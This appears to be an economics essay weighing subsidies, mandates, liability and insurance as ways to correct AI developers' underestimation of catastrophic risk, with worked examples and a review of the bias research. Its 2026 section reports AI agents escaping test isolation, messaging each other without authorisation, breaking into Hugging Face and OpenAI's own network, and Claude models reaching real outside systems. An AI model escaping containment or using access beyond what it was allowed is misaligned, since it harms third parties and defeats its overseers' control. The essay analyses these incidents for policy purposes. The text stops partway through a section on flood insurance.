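# Subsidies versus mandates for correcting AI developers' underestimation of catastrophic risk

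## Why a developer may take too little care, and how each remedy works

A government can use subsidies or mandates to get a company to take more care than it otherwise would. A subsidy is public money or a tax reduction for a firm that takes a stated precaution, and the firm can decline it. A mandate is a legal duty to take a precaution, pass a test or carry insurance, with a penalty for failing to do so. Economists developed much of the theory for road accidents, pollution and fuel-hungry cars. It applies equally to frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

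The concern here is tail risk, the chance of a rare event with very large losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets the threshold for a catastrophic accident at $100m of harm. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims of such an accident are mostly strangers to the developer. Customers who think a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the firm bears some of the harm to them through lower revenue. Strangers can't put this pressure on the firm, so the law has to provide more of its incentive to take care.

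### Three reasons for too little care

A developer's managers may underestimate the chance of a disaster or how much a precaution would reduce it. In either case, they will spend too little even on protecting the company itself. The evidence on how far AI developers make these mistakes is mostly indirect. Economists call a cost that people impose on themselves by mistake an internality. In *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities*, Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2012) apply the term to car buyers who give too little weight to future petrol bills and so buy a less fuel-efficient car than is in their own interest.

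The second problem is that even a perfectly informed developer will spend too little on safety if most of the harm falls on other people, because it has no financial reason to count their losses. A cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality. The textbook remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is a corrective tax or subsidy set so that the decision-maker faces the full social cost or benefit of the choice.

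Courts can serve the same purpose by making the firm pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the firm owns. A party that cannot pay the damages it might owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, since either takes everything. In Shavell's model, the firm therefore takes too little care and also engages in the risky activity too much. For example, having only $100m to lose can lead a utility to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

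Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this to AI and argues that no single developer could pay for the damage from a sufficiently bad event. For scale, he cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125bn in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer runs a 1% chance each year of causing a $100bn disaster, somewhat smaller than Hurricane Katrina. A safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5% and cost $200m a year. These figures are invented, and kept simple so that each policy can be applied to them. The safeguard is clearly worth having, because it saves society $500m a year in expectation (half a percentage point of $100bn), which is more than it costs.

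The developer, however, could pay at most $10bn before going bankrupt, so the safeguard's half-percentage-point cut in risk saves it an expected $50m a year. The safeguard costs $200m, so the developer would need a subsidy of $150m to break even. If the developer also believes that the safeguard cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, a fifth of the true amount, it expects to save only $10m and would need a subsidy of $190m.

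| What the developer believes about the cut in risk | Most it would have to pay | Yearly saving it sees | Subsidy needed against a $200m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $10bn | $50m | $150m |
| A fifth of the truth | $10bn | $10m | $190m |
| The truth | $100bn | $500m | none |
| A fifth of the truth | $100bn | $100m | $100m |

Most of the gap in this example is externality. Society gains $500m from the safeguard, but the developer counts only $10m of that. Of the remaining $490m, $450m is harm to others, which a developer with accurate beliefs would also leave out. Teaching the developer the true odds would therefore reduce the subsidy by only $40m. The misjudgment doesn't hurt the developer itself at this price, since it would be right, in its own interest, to decline a $200m safeguard that protects only $50m of its own money. The misjudgment would hurt the developer only if the safeguard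 were priced between $10m and $50m, because it would then refuse a safeguard worth buying.

The developer's beliefs also matter. Its misjudgment of the risk and the externality multiply, so the size of each problem depends on whether anyone has dealt with the other. In the last row of the table, the developer can pay for the whole disaster, so there is no externality, but it still puts the figure at $100m when the true figure is $500m. The misjudgment accounts for all of the remaining $400m.

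### Charges before harm and charges after it

The last row also shows why even unlimited liability is a weak remedy for misjudged risk. A developer pays damages only if the disaster happens, so it weighs them by its own estimate of how far the safeguard changes the odds. If that estimate is a fifth of the true figure, the developer expects the safeguard to save it only a fifth of what it really would in damages. It sees a saving of $100m against a cost of $200m and declines to adopt the safeguard.

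One could raise the damages to make up for this. *Efficient liability law*, a study of disputes in which injurer and victim disagree about the risk, finds that when the injurer is the more optimistic of the two, the best rule makes it pay more than the harm. Farhi and Gabaix's *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* has a similar rule for taxes that people only partly notice, in which the tax should equal the external harm divided by the fraction of the tax that people take into account. By that rule, the developer in the example would have to face damages of $100bn divided by one fifth, or $500bn. Even the $200bn that would be just enough to change this one decision is twenty times what the developer owns.

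Even if developers are rich enough to pay the damages, the remedy has a second flaw: it can lead those who judge the risk correctly to spend too much on safeguards. Facing damages of $500bn, such a developer would expect the safeguard to save it $2.5bn and would pay up to that amount, five times what the safeguard is worth to society. Farhi and Gabaix show that when people differ in how much of a tax they notice, no single rate corrects everyone's behaviour, and a simple limit on quantities may do better than a tax. Their result supports mandates, although work in this field generally favours price-based policies.

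The form of liability also makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives the stronger incentive, because taking due care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. If courts treated the safeguard as due care, a developer that estimated the risk accurately would save $100m in expected liability by installing it (1% of its $10bn in assets), compared with $50m under strict liability. That is still less than the safeguard costs. The developer would need assets of $20bn for the negligence rule to work, and $40bn for strict liability to work. The negligence rule also requires courts to know which safeguards are worth their cost, which strict liability does not.

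A tax charged before any harm occurs is not limited by bankruptcy and does not depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% risk of causing $1m of harm. The firm could not pay $1m in damages, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. In the worked example, the equivalent tax would be $1bn a year without the safeguard and $500m with it. The developer would save $500m in tax by spending $200m on the safeguard, whatever it thinks of the risk. The tax depends instead on the tax authority's estimate of the risk, so the scheme is only as good as that estimate.

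Insurance priced on the firm's own riskiness works in the same way. In Trout's account, the premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time. A judgment-proof firm will seldom buy such insurance voluntarily. With the safeguard in place, a fair premium for the full $100bn would be $500m a year, and nine tenths of that would pay for losses that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims. Making insurance compulsory solves this problem but can backfire. As Shavell points out, if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, full cover removes even the incentive to take care that came from having its own assets at risk. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

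Like the tax, upfront subsidies and mandates can influence a developer that underestimates the risk. A developer that thinks disasters are impossible still values a $190m payment at $190m. The penalty for ignoring a mandate also deters such a developer, provided that inspectors find violations in years without a catastrophe. If a violation is discovered only after a catastrophe, the developer will discount the penalty as it does other charges imposed after harm. It will also discount the threat of losing a subsidy that the government can reclaim only after an accident.

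In this example, a regulator can set the subsidy without knowing much about the developer's beliefs. The developer needs $150m if its beliefs are accurate and the full $200m if it thinks the safeguard is useless. Any degree of underestimation calls for a subsidy between those figures, and the range is narrow because the developer has so little of its own at stake.

### Developers with different costs

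So far a mandate looks at least as good as a subsidy, because it gets the safeguard installed and costs the treasury nothing. Its weakness appears when firms' costs differ. Suppose another developer has the same risk and the same $10bn, but because of how its systems are built, the safeguard costs it $600m a year. The benefit to society is still $500m, so this high-cost developer ought not to install it. A mandate forces it to, at a net loss of $100m a year. Under a subsidy, the developer would count the $190m payment plus the $10m it expects to save. That $200m is less than the $600m cost, so it would decline.

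In *Evaluating Behaviorally-Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky studied a similar choice with two randomised experiments on light bulbs, and found that moderate subsidies for energy-saving bulbs raised consumer welfare more than a ban on traditional ones. A ban denies the traditional bulb even to buyers who have good reason to want it, much as the mandate forces the safeguard on the high-cost developer. The parallel is loose, because a person who buys the wrong bulb mostly wastes their own money, while a developer that wrongly declines a safeguard puts other people at risk.

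A flat subsidy can also be too small. A developer whose safeguard costs $400m should install it, because the net social gain would be $100m, but it will also turn down $190m. To reach every developer with a cost below $500m, the government would have to offer $490m, which is $300m more than the low-cost developer needs. If costs vary widely between developers, flat payments will either overpay some or miss others that the government ought to reach. Subsidising a share of the cost avoids this problem, as the matching rate below shows.

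### When the regulator is wrong

The analysis above assumes that the regulator knows how well the safeguard works. Suppose instead that the regulator believes it cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, when the true figure is 0.9%, a reduction worth $100m a year to society. A mandate then wastes $100m a year, because the safeguard costs $200m and brings only $100m in benefits. The $190m subsidy wastes the same amount, but taxpayers rather than the developer bear nearly all of the cost.

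In this case, the developer that believed the safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point was right. It is free to decline the subsidy but has no reason to, because the $10m it expects to save and the $190m of public money cover the $200m cost. A subsidy large enough to persuade a developer that underestimates a safeguard will also persuade one that judges it correctly. The right to decline protects society against safeguards that are too expensive for a particular firm, but it does little against safeguards that do not work.

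Allcott and colleagues estimated the size of this danger in a simulation of the American car market. They calculated the best policy assuming that buyers count three quarters of their future petrol costs, then tested what would happen if that assumption was wrong. If buyers actually gave petrol costs too much weight, at the upper end of the estimates then available, the supposedly optimal policy was $2.8bn a year worse than doing nothing. If buyers undervalued petrol costs by more than the policy allowed for, the loss compared with the best policy was much smaller, at $296m a year. These figures apply only to cars and can't be used to estimate the likely size of errors in AI policy, where there are no comparable measurements of the bias.

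The regulator's ignorance is also the main reason to keep liability even where it deters poorly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), both instruments work imperfectly, safety rules because the regulator does not know each firm's risk and liability because some firms escape suit or cannot pay. Either can be the better instrument, but using both is generally better than relying on one. A developer that must install the prescribed safeguard and could still lose $10bn in a liability suit has some reason to take precautions the regulator doesn't know about.

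### The matching rate

Developers usually decide how much to spend on safety, not just whether to install a single device, and a subsidy usually covers a share of each dollar they spend. The right share can be derived by adding misjudgment of risk and a subsidy to the basic model of care in Shavell's survey.

Let x be yearly spending on care and p(x) the yearly probability of a disaster, which falls as spending rises, though by less with each further dollar. If the disaster costs society L, the total social cost is x + p(x)L. This is lowest where the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

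−p′(x) × L = 1

Here −p′(x) is the drop in probability that one more dollar buys. The developer's sum differs in three places. It bears a loss of only A, it perceives only a fraction q of the true drop in probability, and with a matching rate of s it pays only 1 − s of each dollar. It stops spending where

−q × p′(x) × A = 1 − s

The government wants the developer to stop at the social optimum, where −p′(x) is equal to 1/L. Putting 1/L into the developer's condition gives qA/L = 1 − s, and therefore

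s = 1 − qA/L

In the example, q is one fifth, A is $10bn and L is $100bn, so the rate is 98%. If the developer had accurate beliefs, q would be 1 and the rate would be 90%. If it could pay for the whole disaster but still underestimated the risk reduction by the same factor, the rate would be 80%. With full liability and accurate beliefs, the rate would be zero.

Unlike the flat payment, a 98% match also separates developers by cost. The low-cost developer accepts because it would pay $4m (2% of $200m) and expects to save $10m. The high-cost developer declines because it would pay $12m, more than it expects to save. Developers accept if the total cost is below $500m, which is also the benefit to society.

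However, such high rates leave little room for error, because the developer's choice depends on the small share it still pays, and a slight error in the rate can double or halve that share. If the developer perceives two fifths of the true reduction rather than one fifth, the correct rate is 96%. At 98%, it would accept any safeguard costing up to $1bn for a benefit of $500m. Setting the rate too low is as bad. At 90%, a developer that perceives only a fifth would accept safeguards costing up to just $100m, so it would not buy the $200m safeguard.

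At a subsidy rate of 98%, the developer also has almost no reason to keep costs down and a strong incentive to relabel, meaning to report ordinary spending as subsidised safety work without changing what it does. If it can pass off $100m of routine engineering as safety work, it collects $98m. The formula assumes that the government can tell safety work from routine engineering.

### What the example leaves out

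The calculations assume a risk-neutral developer and a disaster of fixed size. They also ignore a complication in the judgment-proof problem. If the disaster happens, damages take everything the firm has left, including any money it saved by spending less on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. Shavell shows that a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p dollars, where p is the probability of the accident. At a 1% risk the discount is one cent per dollar, which is small enough to ignore for tail risks.

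Friedman argues that developers skimp on safety partly because diverting computing power and staff to it would put them behind faster rivals. Suppose $50m of the safeguard's $200m cost were business lost to competitors. Other firms would gain that $50m, so society would not lose it, but a subsidy would still have to cover it. A mandate that binds every developer at once would largely remove this loss, because no rival could gain an advantage by skipping the safeguard. Friedman adds that tools for controlling AI systems are easy to copy once released. Their benefit to society can therefore exceed the reduction in the inventor's own risk, which further widens the gap between private and social value.

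A subsidy also works only on firms that weigh the costs and benefits of a safeguard. Allcott and colleagues describe a plausible form of bias in which no biased buyer is close enough to switching for a subsidy to change their decision, so it distorts only the choices of people who were already choosing well. A subsidy would likewise fail to influence a developer whose managers never consider the safeguard, but a mandate would still apply to that developer.

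The $190m subsidy is a transfer and not in itself a loss to society, but the taxes that fund it distort the economy. If raising a dollar did 20 cents of damage, the subsidy would cost society $38m a year. The safeguard's net benefit would fall from $300m to $262m, so it would still be worthwhile, but a safeguard whose benefit barely exceeded its cost might not be.

### The scale of the risky activity

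The safeguard leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, an expected loss of $500m. Neither a subsidy nor a mandate makes the developer pay for that remaining loss, so neither gives it enough reason to consider whether the project should go ahead at all. Shavell criticizes safety regulation in general on the same grounds, because a firm that obeys the rules owes nothing for the harm its activity is still expected to cause. Allcott and colleagues describe a similar problem with cars, where people will still drive too much even if a subsidy can get them to buy the right number of efficient vehicles.

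One measure of the problem is the minimum a project must earn each year, before safety costs and damages, for a developer to run it. This example assumes the developer has accurate beliefs.

| Policy | Yearly earnings at which the developer goes ahead |
|---|---|
| None | $100m |
| Subsidy of $150m for the safeguard | $100m |
| Mandate for the safeguard | $250m |
| Tax equal to expected harm, in place of liability | $700m |
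| What society would want | $700m |

With no policy, the developer counts only its own expected damages, which are 1% of $10bn, or $100m. The mandate halves those expected damages but adds the $200m cost of the safeguard, which is enough to close the least profitable projects. The subsidy closes none, because it pays the developer just enough to make up for the safeguard and leaves the project as attractive as before, when it was already too attractive. If the government offered every developer $190m to make sure that those who misjudge the risk adopt the safeguard, a developer that judges the risk accurately would go ahead with a project earning only $60m. The subsidy would then create new risky projects.

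Only the tax on expected harm leads a developer to choose both the right level of care and the right scale. A subsidy could too if combined with a charge on the remaining risk, but setting that charge requires an estimate of the risk, and a government confident enough in its estimate to levy the charge would have less need of the subsidy.

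## Do AI developers underestimate rare disasters?

The worked example assumes that the developer perceives only a fifth of a safeguard's protection. Psychologists and economists have studied how people handle rare risks in other settings. Since July 2026 there has also been direct evidence from AI companies, whose models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

### The psychology of rare risks

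People do not always underrate rare events. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked subjects to choose between gambles with stated odds and worked out how much weight each probability carried in the choice. They fitted the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight in the decision, and γ is about 0.69 for losses. By this formula, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 0.5% chance gets about 2.5%. A developer that behaved like these subjects would value the safeguard in the worked example, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, at nearly three times what it saves the firm.

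However, the formula is unreliable close to zero. Trout describes how people tend to either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them. They may be sorting chances into coarse categories such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". People who worry more start paying attention at a lower probability and buy more insurance. Events that come easily to mind also seem more likely. No AI accident has yet done damage on the scale of a major hurricane, so developers have no vivid example to recall. They may plausibly treat such an accident as impossible, but a well-publicised disaster could make them overweight the risk instead.

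Optimism about oneself is a different mistake from underestimating the average risk. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 1% at every developer. An optimistic manager might correctly put the industry average at 1% but their own company's risk at 0.2%. A manager who underestimates the average would put both at 0.2%. The two would take equally little care, but publishing accident statistics for the whole industry would correct only the second manager. The optimist already accepts those statistics and thinks they describe other companies.

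Most of this research concerns consumers, including householders who go without flood cover, but some of it concerns people who run companies. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners. They asked each owner for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed and that similar businesses would. 81% of owners put their own odds at seven in ten or better, and a third were certain of success. Owners gave similar businesses noticeably lower odds, which is optimism about oneself in the sense just described. Unlike a rare disaster, however, the failure of a small business is common, and its owner bears much of the loss.

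*Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, bears more directly on extreme outcomes. It used ten years of surveys in which finance chiefs forecast the American stock market's return over the following year. Each also gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be worse, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be better. If they had judged the uncertainty correctly, the actual return would have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so only 36% of the time. Executives who gave overly narrow ranges for the stock market also did so for their own companies, and those companies invested and borrowed more.

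This is good evidence that experienced managers underrate one-in-ten surprises. We can infer little from it about how they judge one-in-a-hundred events, whose probability people may round to zero. Trout adds that older firms in industries that have already suffered a catastrophe tend to manage rare risks better. He expects the biases to be strong in AI because the industry is young and has many venture-backed companies.

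### The winner's curse

An industry can behave as if it underestimated a risk even when its members are right on average. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, if several AI developers are considering the same dangerous step, the first to take it is likely to be the one that thinks it safest.

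Suppose that the true chance of disaster is 1% and that five developers estimate it independently, each equally likely to arrive at any figure between zero and 2%. Their estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of the five will average only a third of 1%. With n developers the expected lowest estimate is 2% divided by n + 1, so with ten developers it falls below a fifth of 1%. A policy designed for the average developer would therefore be too weak for the developer with the lowest estimate, which is the one that matters most. If that developer, among five, values safeguards at a third of their true benefit, it needs a matching rate of about 97%, compared with 90% for a developer that judges the risk correctly.

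The size of this effect depends on how much the estimates vary. Developers that rely on similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so the lowest risk estimate will be close to the others, but the average will also be unreliable. A developer can also correct for the curse by treating its rivals' caution as evidence of danger. Trout says established insurers have learned to do something similar, and charge more for risks they are unsure about. A company may also move first for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, such as having more money or computing power, so moving first is only weak evidence that it underestimates the danger.

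### What developers expected in 2026, and what happened

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools for multi-step tasks. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

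On 9 July, between those two events, OpenAI released a new family of models and published its safety findings in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card rated the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical", the top rating. In OpenAI's tests, the model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Within days, agents running on Sol were taking part in an autonomous attack on a real company.

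That doesn't make the rating wrong. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. Most of it came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that the system card did not cover. Hugging Face also may not count as a hardened target. In September, OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. This doesn't mean the earlier model's rating was too low, but a developer whose models can move up a level in two months has little time to correct a mistaken estimate.

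OpenAI's assumptions about containment are a better test of its foresight. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". The company already had evidence that this understanding was out of date. In May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents without authorisation, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents under test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing two days later. It did not detect the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

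OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had not yet understood their wider implications, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the communication between agents was. So part of the problem was that knowledge inside the company did not reach the people who could act on it. A company can fail in this way even if no manager has estimated the probability of an escape, and the effect on its precautions is much the same as if a manager had underestimated it.

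METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Their work is independent evidence of how large the failure was, but it does not show what OpenAI's managers had expected.

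Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was also surprised, and found the incident far more severe than she expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating, even though OpenAI had already announced the incident. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. If an outside specialist could misjudge the event so badly after it had happened, commercial optimism is probably not the only reason OpenAI misjudged it beforehand.

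OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither it nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew this was false. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

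Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Treating a risk of that size as zero would matter little to a company planning a single run, but it would be a serious error for one planning 141,000 runs, which should expect about six break-ins. The calculation is only illustrative, because a mistake in setting up the tests caused the incidents, and four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise. Anthropic concludes that a test containing only fictional targets can look low-risk when it isn't, and that the company needs to change how it models such threats.

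Meta made a similar disclosure about its own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These cases should be interpreted cautiously, because a developer with accurate beliefs would still be surprised sometimes, and accidents attract more attention than correct forecasts. None of the incidents caused $100m in harm, Trout's threshold for a catastrophe. But several developers made the same kind of mistake within a few months, and at Anthropic it went unnoticed for about three months. It is reasonable to conclude that developers underestimated the chance that a model under test would reach outside systems. The incidents do not show whether they also underestimate the risk of catastrophes, and developers' public statements suggest that they do not.

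### Leaders who state high odds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Axios AI + DC Summit in September 2025 that there is a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse of AI.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he rounds the danger to zero, but it is also hard to compare with yearly estimates of risk because the figure, as Mint reported it, had no time limit. A steady risk of 1.1% a year adds up to 25% over 25 years, and a risk of 5.6% a year does so in five. The figure also covers AI as a whole, not only Anthropic. Someone could sincerely believe it and still be too optimistic about their own company, like the business owners who gave their competitors worse odds than themselves.

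Critics in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the danger to help Anthropic's reputation and business, while he maintains that his concerns are genuine, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Warnings from employees who give up something by speaking are harder to dismiss as marketing. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

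Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the legal filing a company must make before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for its own risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic tells investors that its models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate or safeguard them adequately. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company also cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes an admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

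The prospectus is evidence that Anthropic's managers have considered these outcomes. It is weaker evidence of how likely they think the outcomes are. Companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks, and they have reason to include even remote ones because disclosure may protect them if shareholders later sue. The passages quoted in the press also give no probabilities for any of the dangers.

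### Competition, harm to others or mistaken belief

A developer that warns of disaster but carries on may still understand the risk. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, such a company faces a collective-action problem, the same fear of falling behind rivals that Friedman describes. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm it does to the public. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it under contracts it cannot cancel, which makes any pause expensive. Trout points out that managers usually hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they gain little by preventing an accident that will probably not happen in their time.

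Anthropic's founders offer a more favourable explanation. They say they created the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers, and they present the share sale as a step towards reducing the risk. If having a careful company at the forefront makes disaster less likely, they can believe the risk is high and still have good reason to proceed. But this reasoning depends on their own estimate of how much safer they are than their rivals, and optimism about oneself distorts such estimates.

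Spending figures alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. A developer that has $10bn to lose but perceives only a fifth of the true reduction in risk expects the safeguard in the worked example to save it $10m a year. A developer with accurate beliefs but only $2bn to lose expects the same saving. Neither will pay more than that for the safeguard, so an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which developer is mistaken. The explanations do lead to different predictions about other decisions.

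| Reason for too little care | Does the developer neglect cheap protection for its own systems? | Does it want a rule that binds every rival? | Does better information alone make it take more care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misjudges the risk | Yes | Not for its own sake | Yes |
| The harm falls on others | No | No | No |
| It fears losing to competitors | Only where protection costs time | Yes | No |

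Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI had every reason to prevent this, so indifference to outsiders cannot explain the failure. Competition might explain it, since stopping the tests in June would have slowed the company down. Competition is a less likely explanation at Anthropic, where checking the internet connection beforehand would probably have prevented the incidents with little effort. The remaining explanations are misjudgment or the kind of mistake that even a company with accurate beliefs sometimes makes.

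Anthropic's response also points to misjudgment. It began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and stopped all its cyber evaluations that same day, after finding suspicious transcripts. Its legal liability and its rivals had not changed in the previous week, and the main change was in what it knew. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's experience had also shown how much bad publicity such an incident could bring. OpenAI's later changes are harder to interpret because by late August it was also dealing with a subpoena from the Alabama attorney general's office.

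The evidence better fits competition as the reason developers keep building more capable models. The Common Dreams piece quotes Amodei as writing in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This is what one would expect from a developer that wants to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. However, a developer risks little by supporting a restriction that may never come into force. A developer that is too optimistic about itself might also favour a rule because it believes only its rivals would have to change.

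The evidence so far therefore supports different explanations for different decisions. Developers appear to have misjudged the risk of running dangerous tests with weak containment. But at least some of them say the danger from the technology is large, so their decision to keep developing it seems to have more to do with competition and with the fact that they would not bear the harm themselves.

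Better evidence would have to come from recorded predictions. Before each testing programme, a developer could write down the probability that a model will reach an outside system, then later compare its forecasts with the results. If it gave a 1% chance for each of 200 independent programmes and models reached outside systems in six of them, that would be strong evidence that its forecasts were too low, because accurate forecasts would be followed by six or more such failures less than 2% of the time. Records of what managers believed would also help show whether they thought the risk was low or accepted a risk they thought was high.

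Fuller investigations would also help show how far a developer is to blame for an agent's misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether such misbehaviour emerged suddenly or can be traced to particular training runs. OpenAI has already found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model. A developer could have noticed a gradual increase like this, but would be much harder to blame for a sudden change.

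Even with such records, nobody could say how far a developer underestimates the risk of catastrophe, because there is no agreed true probability to compare its estimate with. A period without disasters is weak evidence about the probability of a rare event. If ten developers each operated for three years without a disaster, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 9.5% per developer. Ruling out the 1% yearly risk in the worked example would take about 300 disaster-free developer-years, and each new generation of models would change the risk during that time.

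## Flood and unemployment insurance: misjudged risks to oneself

Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but floods and job losses are common enough for economists to measure. Researchers can compare what people will pay for insurance with what it pays out, which gives some idea of whether those who turn it down are making a mistake. In both cases, the losses fall largely on the person who decides how much care to take. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about mandates. In American flood insurance, a mandate did better than free choice, while in Swedish unemployment insurance, a large subsidy with free choice did better than a universal mandate.

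### Flood insurance in the United States

Standard American home insurance does not cover floods. Since 1968 the federal government has sold most flood cover through the National Flood Insurance Program. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2021) reports that the programme has more than five million policies and over $20bn of debt.

The programme combines a subsidy with a mandate. In high-risk zones, it deliberately charged less than the expected cost of insuring older houses, partly to encourage people to insure. These houses were built before the programme had mapped the area and set a minimum height for foundations. Newer houses also received some subsidy, because many flood maps were out of date and premiums had not kept up with claims. The law required owners in high-risk zones with federally backed mortgages to buy the insurance.

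The government did not enforce this rule, and many homeowners had never heard of it. In a case study Wagner cites, 16% of high-risk homeowners had flood insurance, although 45% had mortgages that made it compulsory. She also cites an estimate that 97% of policyholders had bought their cover by choice. The programme is therefore better evidence of the effect of a subsidy alone than of a mandate.

Wagner's data cover almost 12 million policies and about 746,000 houses in the high-risk flood zones of 20 Atlantic and Gulf states, from 2001 to 2017. Fewer than 60% of homeowners had flood insurance, even though the average premium was only about two thirds of the expected payout. People who dislike risk should be willing to pay more than the expected payout, but Wagner estimates that only about half of the homeowners in these zones would have paid even that much.

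To measure the effect of price, she used two laws, passed in 2012 and 2014, that raised premiums for older houses and left newer ones largely unaffected. She compared older and newer houses in the same postal district that had experienced similar floods. Each $1 increase in the annual price per $1,000 of cover reduced the share of homeowners with insurance by 2.7 percentage points. That means a 1% rise in premiums reduced the number of insured homes by about 0.25%.

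Because demand responds so weakly to price, a larger subsidy would do little to increase coverage. If demand kept responding at the same rate, giving the insurance away would raise the share of insured homes only from just under 60% to about 75%. The government would have to pay the remaining homeowners to accept it. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the prices Wagner observed, and people might respond differently to free insurance, but it shows why she turned to a mandate.

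### Why homeowners turned down cheap insurance

A low price does not prove that refusing was a mistake, because the people who declined might have been safer than average and the premium a bad deal for them. Economists call it adverse selection when riskier people are keener to buy insurance, which raises the insurer's costs. If homeowners had private knowledge of their own risk, the safest would have dropped out first when premiums rose, and the average payout on the remaining policies would have increased. Wagner found no measurable change in that average.

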